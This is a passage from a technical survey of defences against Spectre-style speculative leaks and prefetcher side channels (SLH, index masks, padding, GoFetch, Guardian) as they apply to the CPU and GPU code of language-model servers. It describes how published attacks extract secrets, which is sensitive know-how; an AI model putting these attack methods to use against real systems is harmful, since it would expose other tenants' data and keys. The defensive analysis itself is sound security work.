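On the same two workloads, SLH reduced speed by 36.4% and queries per second by 29%. To serve the same traffic, an operator would need about 1.4 times as many machines with SLH and 2.6 times as many with automatic fences. SLH leaves reads from fixed addresses unprotected to save time, does not protect secrets that are already in registers, and must be combined with other defences against wrongly predicted jumps.

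### What Ultimate SLH added

Zhang, Barthe and colleagues showed in *Breaking and Fixing Speculative Load Hardening* how secrets already in registers can leak. Their victim program processes secret values with careful code and public values with faster, leaky code. The attacker trains the processor to expect public data, so it briefly runs the leaky code on a secret without ever reading out of bounds.

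In Zhang and colleagues' first experiment, the victim program was protected by LLVM's default form of speculative load hardening (SLH). It ran 48 copies of one instruction if the secret was 0 and 48 copies of another if it was 1. A spy program on the same processor core competed for the hardware that one of those instructions uses. The spy's work took about 7 cycles longer when the secret was 1, which was enough to tell the two cases apart. Strong SLH stops this attack by also masking branch conditions and the addresses of writes. Patrignani and Guarnieri had already proved it secure on paper, and Zhang and colleagues built it into LLVM.

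The second experiment defeated strong SLH too. The leaky code repeatedly took square roots and multiplied, then read one fixed memory location. This arithmetic is slower for some numbers than for others. With 45 rounds and a fast number, the processor reached the final read before detecting its misprediction 92.5% of the time on one chip and 96.6% on another, compared with about 5% for a slow number. The attacker learned which number the victim held by checking whether the location was in the cache. The earlier proof was valid, but its model of the processor assumed that arithmetic doesn't leak.

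Ultimate SLH therefore also masks the inputs to arithmetic whose duration varies, and the counters that set how many times certain x86 instructions repeat. It stopped every attack in the paper. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, in a model that includes such timing leaks, speculation reveals nothing about the secrets. They measured the slowdown on an Intel laptop chip using SPEC2017, a standard set of test programs. All forms of SLH slowed the programs substantially, and some programs took three times as long. Ultimate SLH was only slightly slower than the other forms, except in programs heavy on floating-point arithmetic. It was always faster than fences, and more than twice as fast in several cases. Updating the misprediction flag caused a significant part of the slowdown, even when the program never used the flag.

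| Defence | What it covers | Measured cost | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-placed mask | The lookups where a programmer put it | No measurement; about five cycles per lookup by the estimate above | – |
| lfence at every conditional branch | All recompiled code that follows such a branch | 74.8% less speed; 62% fewer queries per second | Google microbenchmarks; a large server program (Carruth) |
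| SLH | Most reads in recompiled code | 36.4% less speed; 29% fewer queries per second | The same two workloads (Carruth) |
| Ultimate SLH | Also writes, branch conditions and variable-time arithmetic | Three times the running time for some programs | SPEC2017 (Zhang and colleagues) |

The gap that Ultimate SLH closes matters less for an untrusted index, because masking the address already keeps the processor from fetching the out-of-range data. It does matter for unprotected code. The plain embedding lookup counted as only a half-Spectre gadget, but the arithmetic that follows it could supply the missing half. Although Zhang and colleagues call their gadgets artificial and unlikely to occur in real software, masking the lookup is worth the five cycles it takes.

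None of these workloads is a model server, where the GPU does most of the computation. Suppose the CPU's share of each step is 10% and the GPU has to wait for it. At the rates Carruth measured on his server program, SLH on all the CPU code would lengthen the step by about 4%, and fences would lengthen it by about 16%. The CPU's share varies between systems, and an engine that prepares the next step while the GPU is busy would slow down less.

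### Testing the compiled code

Reading the source code isn't enough to tell whether a program leaks, because the compiler determines what becomes a branch. Fabian, Guarnieri and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics*, give an example in which a conditional expression selects either an index or 0. All three compilers they tried turned it into a vulnerable branch without optimisation and a safe conditional move with optimisation.

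Their tool, Spectector, therefore examines assembly code. It follows each path through a program and compares what an observer could learn from memory addresses and jumps in a normal run with what the same observer could learn if the processor guessed every branch wrongly. If the wrong guesses reveal nothing more, the program is secure in this model. Fabian and colleagues compiled 15 small vulnerable programs by Paul Kocher, one of the discoverers of Spectre, in various ways to get 240 test cases.

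The Clang and Intel compilers made all 15 programs secure by inserting a fence after every branch. Microsoft's Visual C++ inserts fences only where its analysis detects a risk, and 8 of the 15 programs still leaked with the newer of the two versions tested. Clang's speculative load hardening (SLH) passed in 28 of 30 cases. In one of the two failures, the compiler masked the address of a read but not the value read, so a branch on that value could leak whether it equalled a particular number. Fabian and colleagues think this is probably harmless in practice, because the operating system can keep secrets away from the one address involved. The compilers date from around 2018 and 2019, so the counts may not hold for current versions.

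A tool can also miss a leak by modelling too little of the processor. Fabian and colleagues wrote 18 programs that leak only when two or more kinds of guess go wrong together, such as a guess about a branch and a guess about the order of a write and a read. When Spectector modelled one kind at a time, it classified all 18 as secure.

In *(Dis)Proving Spectre Security with Speculation-Passing Style*, Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues (2026) show how to check whether a program is safe under speculation with older tools that ignore speculation and check only that a program's timing doesn't depend on secrets. They rewrite the program so that the processor's guesses become an ordinary input that the attacker controls. The rewritten program passes the older check if and only if the original is safe under speculation.

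Arranz-Olmos and colleagues tested 16 of Kocher's programs, each in an unprotected version, a version with index masks and a version with a selective form of speculative load hardening (SLH). Three of the 16 masked programs still leaked. All three contained loops, and the automatic tools missed all three leaks at the settings used. One tool stopped after a fixed number of steps, and another tried random sequences of guesses for ten minutes without finding one that exposed a leak. When the researchers supplied such a sequence, the second tool found the leak.

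Arranz-Olmos and colleagues' model lets a wrong guess last indefinitely, while a real processor detects it after a few hundred instructions at most, so these three programs might not leak on actual hardware. They made the model strict deliberately, because they consider it hazardous to let a program's security depend on how far a particular chip runs ahead. But the result shows that a loop can leak even with a mask on every array access, and that a clean report from a tool with a step limit doesn't prove that a program won't leak.

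Neither group tested a large application. Spectector supports a little over 120 x86 instructions and can't handle reads of part of a register, which are common in code that processes text. Arranz-Olmos and colleagues rewrote their test programs by hand and left real libraries compiled with SLH to future work. These methods could currently check a single lookup function extracted from a serving engine.

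### How masks fail

The most common failure is an unmasked lookup. Carruth proposed SLH because hand-placed fixes depend on someone recognising every vulnerable site, which he considered impractical for large programs that get less scrutiny than an operating system. A lookup can also appear masked when it isn't. Zephyr (2019), an operating system for small devices, has a 32-bit function similar to the Linux mask, controlled by a build option. When the option is off, calls to the function still compile, but it returns the index unchanged.

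A mask protects the right range only if it uses the correct size. In the earlier example of a model file that declares 200,000 rows but contains 128,256, the mask would compute 199,999 − 130,000 = 69,999. Because the result isn't negative, index 130,000 would pass even though it is beyond the last row. Supplying the size in bytes when the index counts rows would set the limit 8,192 times too high. The size should come from the memory the program allocated, after validation.

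Masking can fail when the program uses a branch to choose the limit. Suppose a server uses a limit of 128,512 for requests with an adapter that adds 256 tokens, and 128,256 for all others. If the processor mispredicts the branch for a request without the adapter, it computes the mask from the larger limit, and t = 128,400 gets through to the smaller table. Arm warns that combining CSEL and CSDB isn't enough when the limit itself depends on a prediction. The program then needs a full barrier, or a flag like the one in SLH that tracks mispredictions across several branches.

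Masking is also harder when one function checks the index and another does the lookup, because the second may not have the limit. The programmer then has to change the second function to accept the limit, and everything that calls it to supply one.

The compiler can also remove the protection. A programmer might write, inside the body of a bounds check, "use t if t is below the limit, otherwise use 0". Because the bounds check has already established that t is below the limit, the compiler removes the second test as redundant, leaving the index unprotected during speculation. The language rules allow this because they don't cover speculation. The Linux kernel uses a macro that hides the index's value from the compiler's optimiser, so the compiler can't conclude that the mask is unnecessary. Arm supplied a built-in function for compilers, `__builtin_speculation_safe_value`, which a programmer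 wraps around the index or the pointer. If the compiler isn't tracking wrong guesses, the function can turn into a full barrier, which is slower but safe.

### Which lookups in a model server are candidates

What follows is analysis of how serving code is built, not a report of tests.

The best candidate for a mask is the lookup that turns token ids back into text, at least where a client can send ids directly and ask for the prompt back. A compact design keeps all the text in one block, and a table records where each token's text starts. For token t, the program reads entry t of the table, then the text at that position. Together, these two reads make a complete disclosure gadget. If the table holds full memory addresses instead of positions, an attacker could learn only secrets that happen to look like valid addresses. To turn text into ids, tokenizers often use tables with one entry for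 each possible byte. These need no mask because a byte can't exceed 255.

In a scheduler, the indices to examine are adapter ids and any request or slot numbers that a client can specify. An adapter's entry typically contains pointers to its weights, and the program follows them immediately, which makes a complete gadget. It is better to mask the address than the index here, because a masked index can become 0, and slot 0 may be in use.

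Before picking the next token, the sampler changes the scores specified in a client's token-bias list. These changes write to memory, and Carruth and Arm describe attacks that exploit speculative writes. In these attacks, the processor briefly writes past an array, overwrites the address of the code it will run next, and continues from there. An attacker has less control in the sampler, because the program adds the client's number to whatever is already in memory. Masking the index protects both the read and the write. SLH doesn't mask writes, because Carruth expected masking all of them to slow programs too much. Instead, it protects the later read of the overwritten address. These CPU results don't directly apply if the sampler runs on a GPU.

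These defences are harder to apply in Python. When a Python program looks up entry t of a list, the interpreter, which is written in C, checks the bounds with a branch and then follows a pointer from the list to an object. Programmers can't fix this from Python, because even a simple & makes the interpreter run many instructions, including branches. The server's operator could recompile the interpreter with SLH, but would then have to recompile every native library the server loads. Most of these libraries are distributed as binaries, and some, such as NVIDIA's GPU libraries, come without source code.

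SLH is less useful when only some of the code is hardened. If an unhardened interpreter checks t and then calls a hardened native function, the flag won't show whether the processor guessed the interpreter's check wrongly, because both Carruth's and Arm's versions track only branches in hardened code. A hand-placed mask inside the native function would still work, since it repeats the comparison. In a mixed program, a few masks where indices enter native code may therefore protect these lookups better than applying SLH to only some of the libraries.

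For a closed-source library, an operator can write a small C function that masks the index before passing it to the library. The library then computes the address from the masked index, so the address has a data dependency on the mask. The function doesn't mask numbers that the library calculates itself or reads from a model file.

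## What does padding an array add, and where does it stop helping?

If an array's size is a power of two, a single AND can keep every index inside it. Few arrays have such a size, but a program can add unused entries until they do. Linux developers combined this padding with a mask in January 2018 to protect BPF, a part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users. The kernel checks each program for safety before running it, but the program still chooses the indices for its array lookups, so a user could have made the kernel carry out a Spectre v1 attack on its own memory.

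### The repair to Linux's BPF arrays

Suppose a user's program asks for an array of 100 entries. The repaired kernel allocates 128 and leaves the last 28 as zeros. A lookup still rejects any index of 100 or more. It then ANDs the index with 127, which is seven ones in binary, so only the lowest seven bits remain and the result is between 0 and 127. Starovoitov explains in the change description for *bpf* that a speculative read can therefore reach only a valid entry or a zero from the padding.

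The array needs both the mask and the padding. The AND leaves an index of 110 unchanged, so without padding the program would read past the hundredth and last entry. The mask is still needed because an index of 5,000 would otherwise read beyond the padding.

Code could reach these arrays in several ways, and each needed a mask. One BPF program can jump to another by looking it up in an array of programs, so Starovoitov masked that index too. Another developer noticed that an attacker might not need to load a program, because ordinary system calls can also read the arrays. A model server may similarly read one table from its request handler, its administration interface and its logging code.

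### Could the processor skip the mask?

In *bpf*, the mailing-list discussion of the change, Arm engineer Rutland (2018) doubted that the mask would always work and described two ways it could fail. A compiler might add a test that skips the AND when the mask is all ones, and the processor could then mispredict that test. Or the processor might predict the mask's value before it arrives from memory. If it predicted all ones, the AND would change nothing.

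Starovoitov replied that he had worked on several compilers and had never seen one replace an AND with a branch, because the branch is slower. Compilers substitute branches only for slow operations such as division. He also argued that a processor that predicts values would pick likely ones, since continuing with a random mask would fill the cache with useless data. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, said he knew of no processor that speculated past a mask, and considered masking safer than trying to limit branch prediction. His one condition was that the program compute the mask by arithmetic, without a branch.

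Will Deacon of Arm checked the company's processors and reported on 10 January that masking was sufficient on all of them. He withdrew this on 5 February. An internal miscommunication had left him unaware that processors with value prediction had already shipped widely. Arm was still investigating whether those processors could defeat the BPF mask, but Deacon said the kernel's general masking function would get the CSDB barrier on 64-bit Arm. Alan Cox wrote that Intel believed its Core, Atom and Knights processors were safe, and that some of IBM's Power chips had speculated on data.

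So Rutland was right to ask about the hardware, although the thread doesn't establish that anyone could exploit it. His compiler objection was weaker, at least for a plain AND. A server can compile the mask into the program as a constant instead of loading it from memory, which leaves the processor no mask value to predict. But on Arm the barrier is still the safer choice.

### Padding the embedding table

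Padding rounds the embedding table's 128,256 rows up to 131,072, which is 2^17, so the mask is 131,071. At 8,192 bytes per row, the padded table occupies exactly one gibibyte (GiB), or 2^30 bytes. The following table shows what a speculative read reaches for four values of t.

| t | With padding and mask | With padding only |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Row 500 | Row 500 |
| 130,000 | Row 130,000, which is padding | Row 130,000, which is padding |
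| 200,000 | Row 68,928, which is valid | Memory 565 million bytes past the padding |
| −1 | Row 131,071, which is padding | Memory just before the table |

For t = 200,000, the AND removes the bit worth 131,072 and leaves 68,928, a row that anyone may request. In a list of active requests padded to 1,024 entries, the same wrap-around would turn index 1,500 into 476, which might hold another customer's data. A power-of-two mask is suitable only if everyone who can supply an index is allowed to read every entry.

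Padding alone would have to cover every index an attacker could send. For 32-bit token numbers, that means 2^32 rows, or 32,768 GiB. A program could reserve that much address space without allocating memory for it, but it would have to do so for every vulnerable array.

Padding does help with small overruns, such as those from a mispredicted loop over a request's tokens. Suppose the processor executes 300 instructions before it detects the mistake, and each pass through the loop takes ten. It then reads 30 entries too many, or 120 bytes if each entry takes four bytes. A few hundred bytes of zeros after the list would absorb this, and the attacker could not lengthen the overrun by choosing a larger index. The amount of padding needed depends on how far ahead the particular processor runs.

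Padding takes more memory the further the array's length is below the next power of two, and the more values each row holds. Each row holds 4,096 values in the example and more in some larger models.

| Rows | Rounded up to | Extra rows | Cost at 4,096 two-byte values per row | Cost at 8,192 two-byte values per row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128,256 | 131,072 | 2,816 | 22 MiB | 44 MiB |
| 151,936 | 262,144 | 110,208 | 861 MiB | 1.7 GiB |

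A mebibyte (MiB) is 2^20 bytes. The first table grows by about 2%, the second by 73%. Padding lets the server replace the kernel's general mask, which takes about five instructions per lookup, with a single AND. For a 10,000-token prompt, this saves about 13 microseconds at 3 gigahertz. That saving does not justify 1.7 GiB of padding, and the general mask is exact, so it needs no padding. Rounding up makes more sense for small arrays. A list of 1,000 eight-byte entries needs only 192 more bytes.

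Padding can also hide mistakes. AddressSanitizer would not report a read of row 130,000, because the row is inside the allocated memory. If the bounds check were missing, the server would use a row of zeros as the token's embedding and return an answer without an error. Developers should therefore test with the padding removed, or mark the padding so that AddressSanitizer reports any read of it.

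### Why padding for speed doesn't protect the table

Serving engines already commonly pad vocabularies, but they do it for performance. Rounding the number of rows up to a multiple of 64, for example, lets an engine divide the table evenly among several GPUs and suits the block sizes GPUs use for arithmetic. This adds at most 63 rows. The tables with 128,256 and 151,936 rows would gain none, because both numbers are already multiples of 64.

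Even where it adds rows, such padding is not a security boundary. It has no accompanying mask, so an index far out of range lands beyond the padding. The engine doesn't add the extra rows for security, so it might not keep them at zero or preserve them when someone changes the number of GPUs. The padding can even weaken the bounds check, because a program that compares t with the padded number of rows accepts numbers that belong to no token.

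### Prefetchers that treat data as addresses

A prefetcher is a circuit that loads data into the cache before the program needs it. Ordinary prefetchers use only addresses. If a program reads entries 1, 2 and 3 of an array, the prefetcher fetches entry 4. A data memory-dependent prefetcher also reads the stored values and treats them as addresses, or as indices into another array. This speeds up programs that use one lookup to find the next. But the prefetcher doesn't execute the program's bounds check or its mask, and it has no information about where an array ends.

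In 2021, Sanchez Vicarte, Shome and colleagues, in *Opening Pandora’s Box*, analysed a proposed prefetcher for loops that read X[Y[Z[i]]]. The compressed embedding table has this form if each row holds just one code: Z is the request's list of token numbers, Y is the table and X is the codebook. A leak would go like this:

1. The server works through the token list. The prefetcher detects the pattern and calculates where the arrays begin.
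2. While the server processes token i, the prefetcher reads entry i + 4 of the list. Near the end, this entry lies beyond the last token.
3. The prefetcher uses the value it finds there as a row number and reads a byte from that position. If an attacker chose the value, the byte may be a secret far outside the table.
4. The prefetcher uses the byte as an index into the codebook and loads that line into the cache, where the attacker can detect it by timing.

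This can happen without a branch misprediction. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues considered an attacker who runs a BPF program and concluded that, in the worst case, the prefetcher could expose all memory outside the program's sandbox. They had no processor with this prefetcher, so they compared the attack with the published design and confirmed that BPF's safety checks would accept the program.

Padding could help in step 2. If the server puts at least four zeros after the token list, the prefetcher reads a zero and fetches row 0. The zeros would also protect against a simpler prefetcher that follows only Y[Z[i]], because it can leak only the few values just past the end of Z.

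In the BPF attack, however, the attacker also writes the loop. They can store the harmful value in the last valid entry of Z and end the loop one step early. The prefetcher still uses that entry even though the program never does, so no amount of padding after the array helps. A client of a model server controls the token numbers but not the loop. The server could therefore block this method by checking every number before copying it into the list and clearing the rest of any buffer it reuses. If it copies first and checks afterwards, the prefetcher may use an invalid number that the server is about to reject.

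This advice is a precaution, because *Splitting Secrets* (Sharma, Grossman and Kohlbrenner, 2026) reports that every such prefetcher known to be in use treats stored values as addresses, not as indices.

### From Augury to GoFetch

The first such prefetcher found in a commercial processor was Apple's. *Augury*, by Sanchez Vicarte, Flanders and colleagues, reported it in the A14, M1, M1 Pro and M1 Max. They also tested more than 50 machines with Intel or AMD processors and found nothing similar. In their experiments, a program read at least three pointers (stored memory addresses) from an array and followed each one. The prefetcher then followed pointers beyond the part of the array the program had read.

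When the pointers were next to each other, the prefetcher reached 384 bytes past the last one the program had used. When they were 8 KiB apart, it reached 64 KiB, and it worked in both directions. A server could therefore pad against this behaviour by putting 64 KiB of zeros on each side of an array of pointers. This takes little memory for a few arrays but a lot for thousands of small ones.

The leak was also narrow, because the value had to be a valid pointer. In one test, Sanchez Vicarte, Flanders and colleagues placed one of three known pointers after an array and used the prefetcher to work out which it was. They were right 92% of the time with a precise cycle counter and 70.2% with an ordinary system clock. In a server, such a leak would reveal where something is in memory, which can help with another attack, but wouldn't directly reveal the text of a conversation. *Augury* lists speculative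 load hardening among the defences the prefetcher can bypass.

*GoFetch* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that the prefetcher is much less selective. On the M1, a program can trigger it without following any pointers. When a single read brings a 64-byte line into the core's first-level cache, the prefetcher checks all eight of the eight-byte values in that line. It follows any that look like pointers, provided they point into the same 4-GiB region of memory and it hasn't followed them recently. The M2 and M3 behave similarly. Chen and colleagues also found such a prefetcher in a desktop chip from Intel's 13th generation, but it responded only when the program read and followed a series of pointers, as in the *Augury* experiments.

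Padding at the end of an array is useless against the Apple behaviour, because the values that the prefetcher treats as pointers are inside the array. Most secrets don't look like pointers, but an attacker who can send input to the victim may be able to create a value that does and that depends on the secret. Suppose a program combines a secret with the attacker's input and stores the result. The attacker picks an input for which the result looks like a pointer only if one bit of the secret is 1. If the prefetcher loads the line at that address into the cache, the attacker learns that the bit is 1, and can repeat this for the other bits.

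With this method, Chen and colleagues extracted keys from four constant-time cryptographic programs, including Go's RSA decryption and OpenSSL's Diffie–Hellman key exchange. The attacker had to run an unprivileged program on the same machine, but that program shared no memory with the victim. The attack on the Dilithium signature scheme took 10 hours to collect the data and another 5 to calculate the key.

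These targets were not model servers, and the closest equivalent in a serving system would be the API front end, which handles outsiders' input and may hold the keys that encrypt its connections. An attacker would also need to run a program on the same computer, which is more likely on a shared Mac than on a server that runs nothing else. The result for an Intel desktop chip may not hold for server processors.

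### Storing secrets so that they don't look like addresses

Sharma and colleagues' compiler tool puts the padding inside the secret. It splits each 64-bit value into two 32-bit halves and stores each half behind a fixed 32-bit prefix. Each resulting 64-bit word can't be a valid address, so the prefetcher doesn't follow it. When the program reads the secret, it removes the prefixes and rejoins the halves in a register, which the prefetcher can't access.

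Sharma and colleagues tested the tool on an Apple M1 with libsodium, a widely used cryptographic library. On average, programs took about 2.6 times as long when the tool transformed only the reads and writes in the source code, and about 2.7 times as long when it also transformed those the compiler adds. They report these results as slowdowns of 262% and 274%, but their individual results show that the figures are running times as a percentage of the original. Similarly, their reported memory increases of 118% and 121% mean about a fifth more memory. For these averages, developers must mark the secrets by hand. When the tool treated all data as secret, creating one kind of digital signature took more than 90 times as long.

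Such overhead may be acceptable for a server's keys, which it uses briefly, but not for the model's weights. Splitting doubles the space a large secret occupies, and the tool doesn't properly support floating-point numbers, the usual format for weights. Developers also have to recompile every library that handles the secret, and the tool can't transform hand-written assembly code, which many fast libraries contain.

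Turning the prefetcher off is simpler where the processor allows it. Arm processors have a setting called data independent timing (DIT), which programs can switch on themselves. Chen and colleagues found that it disables the prefetcher on the M3 but not on the M1 or M2. On the M1, cryptographic code can run on the slower efficiency cores, where the prefetcher isn't active, although a future chip could change that without notice. Intel's equivalent setting explicitly covers these prefetchers, but only the operating system can enable it. Sharma and colleagues knew of no operating system that lets an ordinary program request it.

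## Can masking separate tenants that share a GPU?

The masking arithmetic that keeps an index inside one array can also confine a tenant's whole program to that tenant's part of a shared GPU's memory. Guardian, a research system, does this by adding two instructions before each memory access, which slowed neural networks by a few percent in its tests. Whether tenants need such masks depends on how the operator shares the GPU.

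### How tenants come to share an address space

A program that uses an NVIDIA GPU creates a context, which holds its memory allocations, its kernels and its page table (the map from its addresses to physical memory). A kernel in one context can't access another context's memory. By default, contexts take turns on the GPU, which is called time-sharing. This keeps tenants apart, but switching takes time, and a kernel too small to fill the GPU leaves the rest of it idle during its turn.

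Many research systems run several tenants' kernels at once by sending them all through one process with a single context. Each tenant gets a stream, which is a queue of operations that run in order, and different streams can run side by side. But all the streams use the same page table, so an address that is valid for one tenant is valid for all of them. Suppose tenant A's server does the embedding lookup on the GPU without checking t. One of A's customers could then make the lookup read tenant B's weights or conversations, and the GPU would raise no error.

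NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) also runs kernels from several processes at once. On GPUs older than the Volta generation, its clients shared one address space, and NVIDIA warned that an out-of-range write could change another process's memory without causing an error. Since Volta, each client has had a separate address space, but when one client makes an illegal access, the other clients on that GPU stop too.

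The failure can spread to a client on a different GPU. In an example from NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, client A runs on GPU 0, client B on GPUs 0 and 1, and client C only on GPU 1. A fatal fault in A also ends B, which shares GPU 0 with A, and C, which shares GPU 1 with B. One bad token number sent to A's server could therefore take down C's server. MPS normally serves one Linux user at a time. It also has a mode for several users, but NVIDIA tells operators to enable it only if they can safely disregard isolation between those users.

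Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides some of NVIDIA's larger GPUs into up to seven instances. According to NVIDIA, each instance has its own path through the memory system, including its own second-level cache banks and memory controllers. This confines memory accesses and faults to the instance where they occur. However, instances come in only a few fixed sizes, and the operator has to stop the running workloads to change them.

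| Sharing mode | Do tenants run at the same time? | Separate memory? | Effect of one tenant's illegal access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-sharing | No | Yes | Only that tenant fails |
| One context with many streams | Yes | No | It may read or change another tenant's data |
| MPS, since Volta | Yes | Yes | All clients on the affected GPUs stop |
| MIG | Yes | Yes | Only that tenant's instance fails |

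### How Guardian confines a program

*Guardian* (Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues, 2024) is a three-part system that uses software to add the missing separation between tenants in a single shared context.

1. A library takes the place of NVIDIA's CUDA runtime and driver libraries, through which programs control the GPU. It intercepts every request to allocate memory, copy data or launch a kernel, and forwards it to a manager, the only process with access to the GPU.
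2. The manager reserves all the GPU's memory and divides it into contiguous partitions whose sizes are powers of two. Each tenant declares at the start how much memory it needs. The manager then places all of the tenant's allocations in one partition and checks that every copy stays within it.
3. Before the programs run, a separate tool rewrites their kernels. It gives each kernel two extra parameters, the partition's starting address (the base) and a mask, and inserts two bitwise instructions before every read and write.

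The tool edits PTX, an assembly-like code that NVIDIA's compiler includes in programs so that they can run on later GPUs. NVIDIA's closed-source libraries contain PTX too, so the tool doesn't need their source code. In PyTorch alone, it found 27,987 kernels with about 2.1 million reads and 860,000 writes.

Intercepting the calls was harder because NVIDIA's libraries use an undocumented function that returns tables of other hidden functions. PyTorch and Caffe, an older machine-learning framework, use about seven of these tables, which contain more than 90 functions. Pavlidakis and colleagues had to write replacements, and a new CUDA release could change any of these functions without notice.

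The two added instructions compute:

safe address = (address & mask) | base

The AND keeps the low bits of the address, which give a position within a partition. The OR then puts that position in the tenant's own partition. In an example from Pavlidakis and colleagues, a partition of 16 MiB, or 2^24 bytes, starts at 0x7fa2d0000000 and ends at 0x7fa2d0FFFFFF. The mask is 24 ones, or 0xFFFFFF in hexadecimal, where each digit after the 0x stands for four bits.

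| Address the kernel computes | After the AND | After the OR | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0x7fa2d0123456 | 0x123456 | 0x7fa2d0123456 | A valid address stays the same |
| 0x7fa2d1000010 | 0x000010 | 0x7fa2d0000010 | An address just past the end moves to just after the start |
| 0x7fa1d0000000 | 0x000000 | 0x7fa2d0000000 | An address in another tenant's partition becomes the first byte of this one |

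The formula works only if the partition starts at a multiple of its own size, because the OR needs the base to have zeros wherever the mask has ones. Rounding up to a power of two also wastes memory, as it did with the padded embedding table. A tenant that needs 17 GiB has to take 32, and on an 80-gigabyte GPU no tenant can have more than 64. Pavlidakis and colleagues also tried a formula that accepts partitions of any size:

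safe address = base + ((address − base) mod size)

Here, mod gives the remainder after division. The calculation takes about 28 clock cycles, compared with 8 for the AND and OR.

### What Guardian costs

Pavlidakis and colleagues tested Guardian on two NVIDIA cards, an RTX A4000 and a GeForce RTX 3080 Ti. They trained and ran neural networks in Caffe and PyTorch, mostly image classifiers such as AlexNet and ResNet-50. The largest runs launched billions of kernels. A network running alone took 9% longer on average with Guardian than with NVIDIA's ordinary time-sharing software.

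Much of that came from intercepting and forwarding calls. With three small networks in Caffe, forwarding alone added between 3.7% and 10%, while the masks and the checks on data copies added another 2.9% on average. The masks add little time because a read from the GPU's main memory already takes between 220 and 350 cycles, and masking adds only 8. If the data were always in the first-level cache, where a read takes 28 cycles, those 8 cycles would make each read almost 30% slower.

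Checking each address with an explicit comparison was much slower, because branches are expensive on a GPU.

| Method | Extra cycles per access | Average running time compared with native CUDA |
|---|---|---|
| AND and OR | 8 | 9% longer |
| Remainder formula | 28 | 29% longer |
| Explicit check | 80 | About 1.7 times as long |

Pavlidakis and colleagues also ran 16 combinations of two to six programs at once. Guardian was 4.84% slower than MPS on average, but with its masks turned off the difference was 0.05%. It was faster than time-sharing, by 23% in the paper's detailed results and by 37% in its introduction. Before loading any data, four clients used 176 megabytes of memory under Guardian and 734 under MPS.

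None of the tests used a large language model. Generating text one token at a time requires reading most of the model's weights from main memory at every step, so the masks might slow generation only slightly, but someone would have to measure this. Guardian's rewriting tool covers the PTX instructions of CUDA 11.7. CUDA has since reached version 13, and an updated Guardian would have to mask any new instructions that access memory.

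Guardian doesn't protect the GPU's heap, constant, texture or unified memory, which Pavlidakis and colleagues left for future work because machine-learning frameworks rarely use them. It also doesn't address side channels, or a tenant who slows the others by overloading the GPU. Because the mask covers a whole partition, it can't protect one tenant's customers from each other, for instance when a valid kernel uses a wrong entry in the block table.

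### When a fault becomes a wrong answer

Suppose a tenant has a 16-GiB partition, and the embedding table starts 2 GiB into it. A customer sends t = 3,000,000, which the server doesn't check. At 8,192 bytes per row, the address is about 24.9 GiB from the start of the partition. If the program ran in its own GPU context, it would probably have no memory at that address, and the GPU would report an error. Guardian's mask instead subtracts 16 GiB, so the read lands 8.9 GiB into the partition. The server uses whatever is there, perhaps some of the model's weights, as an embedding and returns an answer.

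A bad write is worse because it could wrap around and overwrite part of the weights, and every later customer would get answers from a damaged model. Pavlidakis and colleagues point out that only invalid or malicious kernels wrap, and that the manager could detect and stop a kernel that never finishes because of wrapping. But a buggy kernel in an honest tenant's server also counts as invalid, and that check would miss a kernel that finishes on time with a wrong answer.

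The program could instead clamp an invalid index, replacing it with the nearest valid one. For the embedding table, both t = 130,000 and t = 3,000,000 would become 128,255, the last row. The answer would still be wrong, but the server would read only from the table. However, clamping requires the length of each array, and Guardian has only the boundaries of the partition.

Rejecting the request is still the best response to a bad token number. The server can check the number on the CPU with little overhead before it launches a kernel. Guardian's mask can then contain any mistakes that this check misses. During testing, developers can switch Guardian to explicit checks, which detect an access outside the partition and stop the kernel.

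Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS*, found a way to keep the error without letting it spread. They traced how one client's illegal access brings down the others. The GPU's report of the access identifies the client responsible, but the driver's recovery procedure ends a whole group of work queues, and MPS puts every client's computing queues in the same group. Liu and colleagues changed NVIDIA's open-source memory driver to step in before that happens:

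1. The driver uses the report to identify the client.
2. It asks the GPU to suspend the whole group as soon as the blocked access completes.
3. It maps the bad address to a dummy page that holds no other client's data, so the access can complete. This is a kind of padding that the driver adds only when a program needs it.
4. Once the GPU has suspended the group, the driver has the offending client shut down and lets the others continue.

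In one test, a client made an out-of-bounds access while another served a 14-billion-parameter language model on the same GPU. The model server crashed at once without the change, but with it the model's throughput didn't visibly drop. In most of the other tests, shutting down the offending client took 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, but with up to eight faulty clients it took as long as a second. The change adds no work until a fault occurs, and the tenant with the bug gets a failure instead of a wrong answer.

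An illegal instruction or misaligned address in one client's kernel still crashes every client, because the GPU's error signal doesn't identify which client caused the fault. Liu and colleagues handle this with standby copies that share the original's GPU memory. In their test, a standby took over after 355 milliseconds. A malicious tenant could still trigger such faults repeatedly until the operator removed it.

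According to Liu and colleagues, NVIDIA's r610 driver can itself stop some of these faults from spreading between clients if the operator gives each client a fixed share of the GPU's processors. The clients then can't use each other's idle processors. NVIDIA's MPS page describes these fixed shares but doesn't mention the fault isolation, so operators should test it before relying on it.

These results weaken the case for Guardian on recent NVIDIA hardware. MPS already separates its clients' memory there, and Liu and colleagues show that software can contain the most common faults without masking every access. The masks are still useful for systems that put several tenants in one context. Guardian uses this design partly because MPS is closed-source, which prevents changes to how it schedules work.

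### Checking each array instead of each tenant

Other tools check accesses against the bounds of each array. They would catch t = 130,000, which lands past the end of the table but probably inside the tenant's partition.

NVIDIA researchers presented cuCatch in 2023 as a debugging tool. It needs no special hardware, and Pavlidakis and colleagues say it works on PTX, as Guardian does. GPUShield gives each array a random ID and adds a hardware unit to the GPU to check addresses. Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues (2025) write in *GPUArmor* that designs like these typically use a lot of memory or don't scale well. Their own design also keeps a table with the start and size of every allocation and looks up the entry when a program accesses memory, but it divides the work between hardware and software.

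*CHERI-SIMT* (Naylor, Joannou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a larger hardware change based on capabilities, which are pointers that carry their own bounds. *CuSafe* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues) instead presents a software checker for ordinary NVIDIA GPUs. The checker stores some of the information it needs in unused bits of the pointer and the rest next to the array.

| Tool | What it confines or checks | New hardware? | Could an operator use it today? |
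|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | A tenant's partition | No | As a research prototype, after updating it |
| cuCatch | Each array | No | For debugging |
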